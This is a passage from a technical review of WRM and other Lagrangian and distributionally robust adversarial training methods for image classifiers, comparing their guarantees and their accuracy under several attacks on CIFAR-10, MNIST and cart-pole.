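In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that replacing a per-image limit with an average budget of the same size lowered accuracy only when the attack used a suitable loss. Accuracy should fall because the average budget permits every perturbation that the per-image limit does. They attacked leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, with a max-norm budget of 8/255. Average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack, which limits every image separately, and 61.32% under a gradient attack that maximised cross-entropy with an order-2 average budget.

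Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image is misclassified, so an attack that maximises it wastes budget on images that are already wrong. Bai and colleagues replaced it with a loss that is zero on every error. On a correct prediction, the loss is minus the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest. With this loss, the attack reduced accuracy to 45.46%.

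Le and colleagues got much lower figures by splitting the attack into two stages. The first stage looks for the nearest error around each correctly classified image:

1. Pick the wrong labels with the highest scores (three of them on CIFAR-10).
2. For each one, take up to 16 steps that raise its score relative to the correct label's, and stop at the first misclassified input.
3. Halve the interval between the last correct input and the first misclassified one eight times, to get close to the boundary.
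4. Keep the closest error found.

The second stage is a linear programme that determines how much of each image's probability to move to its candidate. For the error rate, the greedy rule above gives the solution.

The table gives results for the ResNet-18, with all distances measured in the max norm.

| Limit of 8/255 applied to | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | None | 84.59% |
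| Each image | AutoAttack | 55.54% |
| Order-2 average | Gradient attack of Bai and colleagues | 46.71% |
| Order-2 average | Two-stage attack | 25.19% |
| Order-1 average | Two-stage attack | 12.89% |

Much of the improvement at order 2 comes from better use of the budget. Le and colleagues ran the older gradient attack at two budgets, moved the resulting candidates closer to the boundary and applied the second stage. Accuracy was then 31.42%. The first-stage search accounts for the remaining drop to 25.19%. As with any attack, a better search could lower these accuracies further.

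The lower figures describe the worst shift of the dataset as a whole, which is the kind of shift that WRM's certificate covers at order 2. They don't mean that invisible perturbations fool the network on three quarters of images. The first-stage search can move an image by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit, and the adversary offsets such moves by barely altering images near the boundary. If an attacker has to keep every image looking unaltered, the per-image limit applies, and the relevant figure is 55.54%. None of the networks tested was trained with WRM, so the experiments don't show whether WRM would do better.

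### Attacking with a different loss from the one used in training

Even with a fixed limit on how far each image can be perturbed, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may not cause an error when another permitted perturbation would. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example with three labels, whose scores at a point $(x_1,x_2)$ are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The data point is $(0,-1)$, its correct label is the first, and the adversary may move it a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

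Cross-entropy is highest at $(0,-0.2)$, where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0. The loss is 0.970, but the prediction is still correct. Moving diagonally to about $(0.57,-0.43)$ gives scores of 0.43, $-0.57$ and 0.57, which is an error even though the loss is only 0.920. The adversary can increase cross-entropy by raising the scores of both wrong labels together, but an error requires only one of them to exceed the correct label's score. This conflict doesn't arise with two labels, because the loss depends only on the difference between their scores.

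WRM's certificate still holds in this example. The highest loss, 0.970, is an upper bound on the loss at the error, and dividing it by 0.693 gives a valid but useless error bound of 1.40. However, counting errors at the inputs with the highest loss can miss errors elsewhere.

Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker and the defender different objectives. For each wrong label, the attacker maximises that label's score minus the correct label's score, and keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. This perturbation causes an error if the exact maximum is positive, and no permitted perturbation does if it is negative. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed input, since cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$ is an upper bound on the zero-one loss. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker does not maximise the loss that the defender minimises.

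Robey and colleagues compared this method with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and ten attack steps each. At the best checkpoint, the two networks had almost the same accuracy under a strong gradient attack, 44.32% and 44.36%. By the end of training, the new method still had 44.12%, while PGD training had fallen to 42.62%. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong loss for the attack. Their results fit that explanation, but stopping PGD training early achieves nearly the same accuracy without running a separate attack for every wrong label.

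WRM's convergence proof would also no longer apply if the attacker and the training step used separate objectives. The proof relies on the penalised training loss having zero slope with respect to the input at the worst-case input. If the attacker maximises something else, the slope there is generally not zero, and a training step that treats the input as fixed no longer follows the gradient of the objective.

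In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) also use separate losses for attacks and training, here under average budgets. They attack with the loss that is zero on errors but train on cross-entropy, because the attack loss is flat on misclassified images and gives the network no gradient to correct them. Fine-tuning with this method improved accuracy under average budgets for networks that already resisted per-image attacks, and it preserved their existing robustness. The gains were smaller for networks pre-trained on tens of millions of synthetic images.

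## How does the method perform against attacks and other adversarial training?

WRM's provable guarantees cover only tiny perturbations of real images, so the evidence that it resists larger ones comes from attacking trained networks. Sinha and colleagues tested it in 2017 on the toy circle problem, MNIST and a simulated control task. The 2020 version of the paper adds tests on photographs of dogs.

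For the circle problem, they drew points from a standard Gaussian in the plane and labelled them by whether their distance from the origin was below $\sqrt2$. They then removed points at distances between 1.09 and 1.84, which left an empty ring where the boundary could go. About 70% of the remaining points lie within the ring's inner edge, so a boundary near the outer edge keeps more of the data out of the adversary's reach. With $\gamma=2$, WRM pushed the boundary farther out than ordinary training or the fast gradient method did, for both ELUs and ReLUs. As described earlier, the boundary was symmetric only with ELUs. The network had six hidden units, so this experiment mainly illustrates what the objective rewards.

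### MNIST with a small budget

The MNIST network had three convolutional layers with ELUs and one fully connected layer. Sinha and colleagues trained it in five ways: ordinary training, the fast gradient method, an iterated version of that method, PGD, and WRM with $\gamma=0.37$. The other three adversarial methods used a distance limit of $\sqrt{\hat\rho}$, where $\hat\rho$ is the radius WRM achieved. Every iterative method took 15 steps in both training and attacks.

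All five networks classified at least 99% of clean test digits correctly. Under PGD attacks in both the Euclidean norm and the max norm, the four adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one. WRM made the fewest in both cases, although it was trained only with the Euclidean cost.

The paper plots these results as curves without exact numbers, but an appendix to the 2020 version gives error rates for WRM with a weaker adversary ($\gamma=1$) under max-norm PGD.

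| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training | WRM, $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 96.5% | 11.2% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 48.4% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 91.6% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 99.4% |

WRM clearly helps here, but the network in Kolter and Mądry's tutorial misclassified only 2.8% of digits when PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.1. That network had a different architecture and was trained against exactly this attack, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two methods. Still, 48.4% is far from the best achievable on MNIST.

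Sinha and colleagues also measured how far a penalised attack moves the test digits at a given penalty weight. The average squared distance differed by orders of magnitude between training methods and was smallest for WRM at almost every weight. They conclude that WRM makes the loss more stable by shrinking its gradients near the data.

But this measure can make a fragile network look stable, because the penalised attack moves an image in proportion to the gradient. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9999, and the difference between its two scores falls by 10 per unit of distance in some direction. The nearest error is 0.92 away. The loss is so flat at the image, though, that its gradient is 0.001, and at $\gamma=0.37$ the ascent stops after moving about 0.0014. It therefore misses much higher values of the penalised loss, such as 9.3 at distance 2. PGD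 avoids this problem by taking steps of a fixed length, so its results are better evidence.

In a further test, Sinha and colleagues lowered the penalty on perturbations until each network misclassified a given digit. The PGD-trained network classified one picture of an 8 as a 0, and the WRM network classified it as a 3. They found WRM's errors consistently reasonable to the human eye, but they show only a few digits, and the ordinary network also classified this 8 as a 3.

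### Larger budgets and max-norm rivals

When Sinha and colleagues halved $\gamma$ to 0.18, which allows larger perturbations in training, the differences between the methods became less apparent. They also compared WRM with other methods trained under max-norm limits, as is usual in this literature. WRM matched these methods when training allowed only small perturbations. When training allowed larger ones, WRM made fewer errors on clean digits and under imperceptible attacks, but more under large attacks, especially max-norm ones. Sinha and colleagues found similar trends when they trained WRM with the squared max norm as its transport cost, using their proximal heuristic.

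In the comparison with WRM's usual Euclidean cost, the rivals' perturbation limit may explain part of this pattern. That limit was the average max norm of WRM's perturbations. A Euclidean adversary changes some pixels much more than others, so its perturbations have a large max norm for their Euclidean size. Suppose it moves an image a Euclidean distance of 1 by changing 50 pixels by 0.14 each. A rival with a max-norm limit of 0.14 can change all 784 pixels by that much, which moves the image a Euclidean distance of 4. The rivals may therefore have trained on much larger perturbations than WRM did, which would help them against large attacks and hurt them on clean digits.

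### Problems with matching by average radius

Matching the competing Euclidean methods at $\sqrt{\hat\rho}$ can instead give them perturbations that are too small. In the earlier linear example, WRM's adversary moved points a distance of 1 at the start of training and 1/4 at the end. A competing method matched to the finished network would train with perturbations of only 1/4 throughout.

The average also doesn't show how much the perturbations vary between images. If 10% of images move a distance of 3 and the rest move 0.1, then $\sqrt{\hat\rho}$ is 0.95, and WRM has trained on some perturbations three times as long as any used to train its rivals. Under an attack of size 2, this could give WRM an advantage that comes from the budget rather than the penalty.

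A more informative comparison would train each method at many budgets and plot its accuracy under attack against its clean accuracy. Sinha and colleagues varied WRM's $\gamma$ against one fixed attack and found that lowering $\gamma$ brought diminishing gains in robustness, but they didn't tune the other methods in the same way.

### How much a weak attack can hide

A 15-step PGD attack is weak by current standards. AutoAttack, the usual test today, also includes attacks that don't use the network's gradients. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the public leaderboard, reports that almost all robust accuracies in a large study were lower under AutoAttack than in the original publications.

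Stronger attacks lower the measured accuracy of some defences much more than others. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from a reported 70.11% to 69.24% at a Euclidean distance of 0.5, while that of a randomised defence fell from a reported 47.6% to 9.92% under max-norm perturbations of 8/255. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) lists a CIFAR-10 defence based on regularisation that scored 52.77% under PGD and 1.35% under AutoAttack. A network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) scored 51.31% under a 50-step PGD attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

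Like PGD training, WRM fits the network to perturbations found by many gradient steps, so its accuracy seems unlikely to collapse completely under stronger attacks. But at large $\gamma$ it approximately penalises gradients, and small gradients can make an attack fail even when the network isn't robust. There doesn't appear to be a published AutoAttack result for WRM that would settle this.

The choice of attack probably didn't favour WRM over PGD training. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) notes that PGD attacks overestimate the robustness of adversarially trained networks, because these networks were trained on such attacks. On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues used almost exactly the attack that the PGD-trained network had been trained on, and WRM still made fewer errors.

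### Photographs of dogs

In the raw-pixel experiment on Stanford Dogs, Sinha and colleagues trained all layers of the ResNet-50 with WRM at $\gamma=1$, using only about 17 photographs per breed. They again set the other methods' perturbation budgets from WRM's achieved radius.

They describe WRM as competitive with the other methods over the full range of perturbations, under both max-norm PGD and the penalised attack. This result is weaker than on MNIST, where WRM came first, but it shows that the training procedure runs on a large network and full-colour photographs without a collapse in accuracy.

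### Balancing a pole

The control task was cart-pole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. An episode ends after 400 steps, or earlier if the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track.

In the robust version, an adversary alters the next state before the agent learns from it. It looks for a state with low reward but pays $\gamma$ times the transport cost of reaching it from the real one. The reward is highest when the pole is vertical, so the adversary tilts the pole a little farther than the physics would. (In full, the adversary also takes future rewards into account, but Sinha and colleagues left this term out of the experiment.)

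They trained one agent with this adversary and one without, then changed the physics. The table gives the number of steps the pole stayed up, averaged over 1,000 trials.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both agents reached 400 steps in three easier environments, with a lighter pole, a longer pole or weaker gravity. The robust agent learned faster in the original environment. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the perturbations made that agent explore more.

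These gains are large and, unlike those in the image experiments, were measured under a change in the environment that no attacker designed. But the only comparison was with an agent that had no robust training. The fast gradient method has no obvious matching perturbation limit here, because the achieved radius depends on which states the agent visits. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial perturbations help in this task, but not that WRM's penalty is better than a fixed limit. The task is also very small, with 30 possible values for the pole's angle and 15 for its speed.

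### Tests by other groups

The independent comparisons are less favourable to WRM, though they come from papers that propose a competing method. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, Yang and colleagues compared WRM with their own version, which averages the loss over Gaussian noise. Under 20-step PGD, with both methods using ELU networks, their version was more accurate than WRM at every $\gamma$ they tried.

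Some of their other baselines look too weak. On CIFAR-10, with attacks of Euclidean size 0.92, their noisy method scored 66.93% and their PGD-trained network only 0.88%. The PGD-trained network also classified 91.90% of clean images correctly, which suggests that its training was barely adversarial. The noisy method's score may also be too high, because an attack that doesn't average over the noise properly will miss errors. RobustBench excludes randomised defences because those without provable guarantees often only make gradient attacks harder.

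*Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) compared WRM on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a method that learns a continuous transformation of the data into its worst-case distribution. The new method was slightly better in all but one case for PGD budgets below 0.2, and much better for larger budgets. This agrees with Sinha and colleagues' finding that WRM falls behind as attacks get stronger.

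Xu and Zhu (2025) report the most discouraging figures in *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They treat WRM's inner ascent as a special case of a sampling procedure that adds random noise to each step to produce a range of bad inputs instead of one. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, WRM misclassified 6.27% of clean images and up to 86.35% under max-norm PGD attacks. They call its improvement over ordinary training marginal.

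The low clean error suggests that their $\gamma$ allowed only small perturbations in training. By comparison, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 that Le and colleagues attacked misclassified 15.4% of clean images but kept 55.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. A smaller $\gamma$ might make WRM more robust but less accurate on clean images, so testing one setting can't establish how robust the method can be.

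A related result suggests that the penalty itself may sometimes help. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) studied how well networks resist types of attack not used in training. Earlier work had combined a Lagrangian penalty with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. Replacing LPIPS with Euclidean distance improved the results, so the paper credits the penalty more than LPIPS.

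### Attacks with an average budget

Most of these tests limit the perturbation of each image separately, whereas WRM's certificate covers perturbations limited only on average. Bai and colleagues noted in 2023 that even papers motivated by distributional threats had evaluated their networks with per-image attacks. That is slightly unfair to Sinha and colleagues, who also used the penalised attack, but that attack fixes the penalty weight, so the average perturbation varies between networks.

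The attack that Bai and colleagues propose spends a chosen budget $\delta$, measured as an order-2 distance. It uses the small-radius approximation described earlier, in which the worst-case loss depends on the root-mean-square gradient norm, here written $\Upsilon$. With Euclidean distances, the perturbation is

$$x'=x+\frac{\delta}{\Upsilon}\,\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

The one-step attack is the same as WRM's first ascent step with $\gamma=\Upsilon/(2\delta)$, so it amounts to choosing the penalty $\gamma$ that uses up the budget. The multi-step version repeats smaller steps and scales the perturbations back whenever they exceed the budget over the dataset as a whole.

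Bai and colleagues found that accuracy dropped about as much for Euclidean budgets as for the max-norm budgets discussed earlier. At a Euclidean distance of 0.5, leading RobustBench networks averaged 75.78% accuracy under AutoAttack and 61.69% under the average-budget attack.

The difference is larger on harder data. Le and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one leading CIFAR-100 network from 73.85% on clean images to 39.43% with a limit of 8/255 on each image. An order-2 average budget of the same size reduced it to 14.70%, and an order-1 budget reduced it to 1.86%.

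Bai and colleagues also estimate accuracy under attack without running a full attack. Suppose the average loss is 0.5 overall and 2.5 on misclassified images, and an adversary can raise the overall average to 1. Their formula gives

$$\frac{2.5-1}{2.5-0.5}=0.75,$$

so the network should keep at least about three quarters of its clean accuracy. For one common architecture, the estimates took 0.55 seconds per 100 images, compared with 401 seconds for AutoAttack. However, the formula is accurate only for small budgets and is not a certificate. At 8/255, the supposed lower bound for some networks was higher than their measured accuracy.

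### Training with an average budget

In a 2025 paper, Bai and colleagues turn this attack into a training method that avoids WRM's fixed multiplier, which they note may be far from the best choice for a given budget. They build on TRADES, an established form of adversarial training that adds the loss on the clean image to a penalty for changing the prediction when the image is perturbed. In the penalty, they replace the limit on each image's perturbation with an average budget across images.

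An average budget is hard to use when training in small batches, because the right perturbation for one image depends on the gradients of all the others. They estimate $\Upsilon$ from a random tenth of the training set and divide the budget among batches in proportion to each batch's root-mean-square gradient. Batches with steeper gradients therefore get larger perturbations, as they would if the same Lagrangian penalty applied to every batch.

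Five networks that already resisted per-image attacks were fine-tuned with the method for at most 20 more passes through the original CIFAR-10 data. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning, with budgets of 8/255 in the max norm and 20 attack steps.

| Original training of the network | Clean | Per-image limit | Order-2 average budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, 100 epochs | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
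| CIFAR-10 only, 115 epochs | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Extra photographs, 400 epochs | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

Accuracy under the average budget rose for all five networks. The two trained only on CIFAR-10 also improved under the per-image limit, while the other three lost between 1.4 and 3.1 points. Bai and colleagues attribute these losses to fine-tuning on the small original dataset after training on a much larger one. The third network lost 3.6 points of clean accuracy and gained 1.2 under the average budget, which seems a poor trade.

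The gains under the average budget are also less certain than the per-image figures. The test attack is almost the same as the training attack, and on another network, Le and colleagues' two-stage attack found many more errors than this kind of gradient attack. Part of the improvement could therefore be resistance to one search method.

### What the most robust networks use

The table also suggests that extra data matters. Before fine-tuning, the two networks trained only on CIFAR-10 scored 57% and 60% under the per-image limit, while the two trained on synthetic images scored about 71% with a somewhat smaller architecture. This gap is larger than any gain from fine-tuning with an average budget, but we can't attribute all of it to data because the networks also differ in their training objectives and length of training.

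The leaderboard supports the same conclusion. *One Stone, Two Birds* lists a network from 2020 with 65.87% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. By 2024 the top two networks had reached 71.07% and 70.69%, according to a copy of the RobustBench table in *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website. Both used very large architectures and 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The first-place paper was about architecture design, and the second-place paper was about generating better images with diffusion models. Newer entries may score higher.

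Neither network used a Lagrangian transport penalty. Both trained against a fixed max-norm limit on each image, which is also what the leaderboard tests. WRM usually uses a Euclidean cost and lets perturbation sizes vary, which puts it at a disadvantage there, so its absence from the top doesn't show that the penalty is a bad objective. Testing that would require training WRM and a fixed-limit method on the same synthetic data with the same architecture, then attacking both under a limit on each image's perturbation and under a limit on the average perturbation.

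Newer work on Wasserstein robustness doesn't always include WRM as a baseline. For example, *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) compares its method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with PGD training and two distributional methods later than WRM, one of them by Bui and co-authors.

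## What do other Lagrangian forms of adversarial training guarantee?

WRM penalizes moving a data point at a fixed rate, and its proofs need that rate to be high. Later methods let the rate change during training, penalize something other than pixel distance, or add another term to the transport cost. Several withstand standard attacks better than WRM, but their theorems establish different guarantees, and some drop the condition that made WRM's inner problem solvable.

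### A transport price that changes during training

Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, restore the minimum over $\gamma$ that WRM drops. The user chooses a radius $\rho$, and training minimises $\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]$ over both $\theta$ and $\gamma$. The derivative with respect to $\gamma$ is $\rho-\hat\rho$, so after each batch of $N$ images they update

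$$\gamma\;\leftarrow\;\gamma-\eta_\gamma\Big(\rho-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N c(\hat x_i,x_i)\Big),$$

where $\hat x_i$ is the perturbed version of $x_i$ and $\eta_\gamma$ is a step size. If the perturbations cost less than $\rho$ on average, the price falls and the adversary can move the next batch farther.

They also change the transport cost. It equals the distance moved up to a limit $\epsilon$, which is also the radius, and beyond that it grows $1/\tau$ times as fast. On CIFAR-10 they use $\tau=4/255$, so it grows about 64 times as fast. As $\tau$ shrinks to zero, moves beyond the limit are ruled out, and their Theorem 1 shows that the method reduces to constrained adversarial training. Every permitted move then has a transport cost of at most $\epsilon$, so an average budget of $\epsilon$ never restricts the adversary and the optimal Lagrange multiplier is zero.

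The theorem also covers TRADES, which penalises changes in the prediction, and MART, which penalises them more on images where the network gives the correct label a low probability. Both losses compare a perturbed image with the original, so each data point in the framework includes a second copy of its image that the adversary cannot alter.

None of this bounds the loss of a trained network. The adaptive penalty weight can also leave the tractable range, and Bui and colleagues report that it tends to fall to zero during training. A weight of exactly zero is hard to reconcile with their CIFAR-10 measurements, because ten unrestrained steps of 2/255 could move a pixel by 0.078, but no pixel moved more than about 0.034. On CIFAR-10, the algorithm also pulls pixels back using a Euclidean penalty but updates the penalty weight from max-norm distances, so the two steps don't optimise the same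 objective.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, with attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel.

| Loss | Fixed limit: clean | Fixed limit: AutoAttack | Adaptive price: clean | Adaptive price: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.4% | 42.5% | 86.4% | 44.8% |
| TRADES | 80.8% | 49.1% | 84.4% | 49.9% |
| MART | 81.9% | 48.2% | 80.1% | 49.1% |

They ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 images, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On the full test set, with a larger network, the gains were 0.5 to 0.9 points. Larger perturbations don't explain all of the benefit. Averaged over six attack sizes, PGD training with a fixed limit of 0.034 instead of 0.031 gained 0.75 points, while the adaptive penalty gained 3.08.

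Their appendix also contains AutoAttack results for WRM on CIFAR-10, so such a test does exist.

| WRM's $\gamma$ | Clean | 200-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.9% | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 33.9% | 32.6% |
| 0.5 | 83.7% | 40.9% | 39.8% |
| 0.25 | 79.4% | 45.4% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 71.6% | 47.5% | 45.2% |
| 0.05 | 65.0% | 46.6% | 43.4% |

AutoAttack lowers WRM's robust accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, so WRM's robustness here isn't an artefact of weak attacks. But WRM reaches 45.2% robust accuracy only when its clean accuracy has fallen to 71.6%, while PGD training with the adaptive penalty reaches 44.8% with 86.4% clean accuracy. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, WRM scored 4.5% under AutoAttack and ordinary PGD training scored 88.9%.

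### A price on clean loss

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, keep the fixed limit on each perturbation and use the multiplier for a different purpose. They look for the most robust network among those whose average loss on clean images is at most $b$. The Lagrangian form is

$$\max_{\nu\ge0}\;\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ell(\theta;x_i+\delta,y_i)+\nu\big(\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)-b\big)\Big].$$

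The multiplier $\nu$ sets the penalty on the defender for clean loss. It rises while the clean loss is above $b$, so training puts more weight on clean images, and falls towards zero once the loss is below $b$.

For a nonconvex problem, the Lagrangian form can have a different optimal value from the constrained one. Let $P^\star$ be the lowest robust loss on the population that satisfies the clean-loss limit, and let $\hat D^\star$ be the value of the problem above. Robey and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

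$$|P^\star-\hat D^\star|\;\le\;M\alpha+(1+\bar\nu)\max(\zeta_R,\zeta_N).$$

The proof uses the fact that the loss can be convex in a network's output probabilities even when it isn't convex in the parameters. If the network class contained a network for every mixture of two networks' outputs, the problem would be convex in the outputs, and only sampling error would remain. The constant $\alpha$ measures how far the class falls short of this, and $M$ is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. $\zeta_R$ and $\zeta_N$ bound the differences between sample and population averages of the robust and clean losses, respectively, and $\bar\nu$ is the larger of two optimal multipliers, one for the sample problem and one for an idealised population problem. With $M=1$, $\alpha=0.01$, $\bar\nu=3$ and $\zeta_R=\zeta_N=0.02$, the gap is at most 0.09.

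The result also assumes that the loss is bounded and that some network meets the clean-loss limit by more than $M\alpha$. Cross-entropy satisfies the conditions on the loss only if the probability of the correct label stays above some positive constant. The size of the sampling errors is also assumed, and the covering-number bounds discussed earlier can exceed 1 for a deep network, which would make the theorem uninformative.

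Under these conditions, at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian at the best $\nu$ has a population clean loss of at most $b+\zeta_N$, but training may not find it. The theorem also concerns exact inner maxima and global minima over $\theta$, and gradient methods guarantee neither for a deep network. It justifies the Lagrangian formulation but gives no numerical bound on how badly a particular network can fail.

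### Sampling perturbations

To avoid the inner maximum, Robey and colleagues replace it with an average over a distribution of perturbations, the linear reformulation that also appears in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Their new result is a formula for the distribution. The density at $\delta$ is proportional to

$$\max\big(0,\;\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)-\mu\big),$$

so perturbations with loss below a threshold $\mu$ get no weight. As $\mu$ approaches the highest loss, the distribution concentrates on the worst perturbations.

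The right threshold $\mu$ is unknown, and the resulting density can be hard to sample, so the method sets $\mu=0$, which makes the density proportional to the loss. The average loss under this density can be far below the worst case. If the loss is 5 on 1% of the permitted region and 1 on the rest, the density puts only 4.8% of its weight on the high-loss perturbations, and the average loss is 1.19.

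The method samples with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps so that the visited points approximately follow a chosen density. Here the gradient steps increase the logarithm of the loss, and a projection keeps the perturbation within its limit. As the noise shrinks to zero, the method becomes PGD. The practical algorithm can therefore be much more adversarial than the density with $\mu=0$, but its samples no longer follow the formula exactly.

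On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, their ResNet-18 networks gave these results.

| Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| Clean loss limited to 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| Clean loss limited to 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| Clean loss limited to 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Sampling with fixed $\nu=0.1$ | 86.4% | 49.5% |
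| Sampling with fixed $\nu=1$ | 84.5% | 45.8% |

The network with a limit of 0.8 beat PGD training, TRADES and MART on both measures. Robey and colleagues attribute their method's robustness to updating $\nu$ during training. The runs with fixed $\nu$ support this only weakly, because a fixed $\nu$ of 0.1 did better on both measures than the adaptive multiplier with a limit of 0.5, and robust accuracy was still rising as the fixed $\nu$ fell to 0.1, the smallest value they tried. The attack was also weaker than AutoAttack.

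### TRADES and its fixed weight

TRADES also trades clean accuracy against robustness, but its user chooses the weight directly. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the error under attack into the error on clean inputs and the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. For two labels, $Y=\pm1$, and a network that predicts the sign of a score $f(X)$, the training objective is

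$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\varphi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where $\varphi$ is a decreasing loss such as the logistic loss. The second term compares the two predictions with each other and not with the true label. A smaller $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on keeping them the same.

Their Theorem 3.1 bounds the error under attack, $R_{\text{rob}}(f)$, relative to the lowest possible clean error, $R^*_{\text{nat}}$:

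$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{nat}}\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi(f)-R^*_\varphi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\varphi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big).$$

$R_\varphi(f)$ is the average clean loss, $R^*_\varphi$ is its lowest possible value, and the function $\psi$ depends on the choice of $\varphi$. The last term counts each input whose prediction a perturbation can change as at least one full error, because such a perturbation makes $f(X)f(X')$ zero or negative, where $\varphi$ is at least 1.

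The bound holds for every data distribution, classifier and positive $\lambda$. Unlike WRM's certificate, it concerns errors directly. However, it contains an exact maximum and an average over the unknown population, so running an attack on a test set can't turn it into a certificate. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight in the sense that, at any level of excess error, some distribution, classifier and $\lambda$ come arbitrarily close to equality. It may still be loose for a particular image classifier. In training, they omit $\psi^{-1}$ and compensate through their choice of $\lambda$.

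An example from the TRADES paper shows why one may have to choose between clean accuracy and robustness. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates over intervals of length $\epsilon$. The best ordinary classifier makes no clean errors, but an adversary can push every input across a boundary, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. A large $\lambda$ favours the accurate classifier and a small one favours the constant classifier. With TRADES, the user learns what clean loss a given $\lambda$ produces only after training, while in constrained learning the user sets a limit on the clean loss and the method adjusts the weight accordingly.

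### Distance between features

Some shifts change an image's pixels a great deal but not its meaning, such as adding colour to a black-and-white digit. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) uses WRM's penalty to prepare a network for such shifts without any data from the new source. The method measures transport by half the squared Euclidean distance between features, the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, and still forbids label changes.

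Volpi and colleagues alternate ordinary training with rounds of gradient ascent on the penalised loss, a procedure they call heuristic. Each round adds the perturbed images to the training set and starts from the images made in the previous round, so later images can move farther from the originals. The network keeps training on old perturbations, which may no longer be the worst ones after its parameters change.

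They do prove what the exact surrogate does at large $\gamma$. Let $v$ be the final-layer weight vector of the correct label minus the average of all the labels' weight vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If the features can take any value, the rise from loss to surrogate lies between

$$\frac{\|v\|^2}{2(\gamma+L_c)}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\|v\|^2}{2(\gamma-L_c)}$$

when $\gamma>L_c$, where $L_c$ is a curvature bound computed from the final-layer weights. (The printed theorem omits the factor of 2 that its proof derives.) The penalty is therefore small where the network already gives the correct label a probability near 1. With ten weight vectors of norm 1, $L_c$ is 20, while many of the experiments used $\gamma=1$ or less. Features that come out of a ReLU are never negative, so they can't take every value either.

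A certificate in feature distance would also be hard to interpret, because training changes the features. Halving every feature and doubling the final-layer weights keeps all predictions the same but divides every transport cost by four. The same radius would then cover larger changes to the images.

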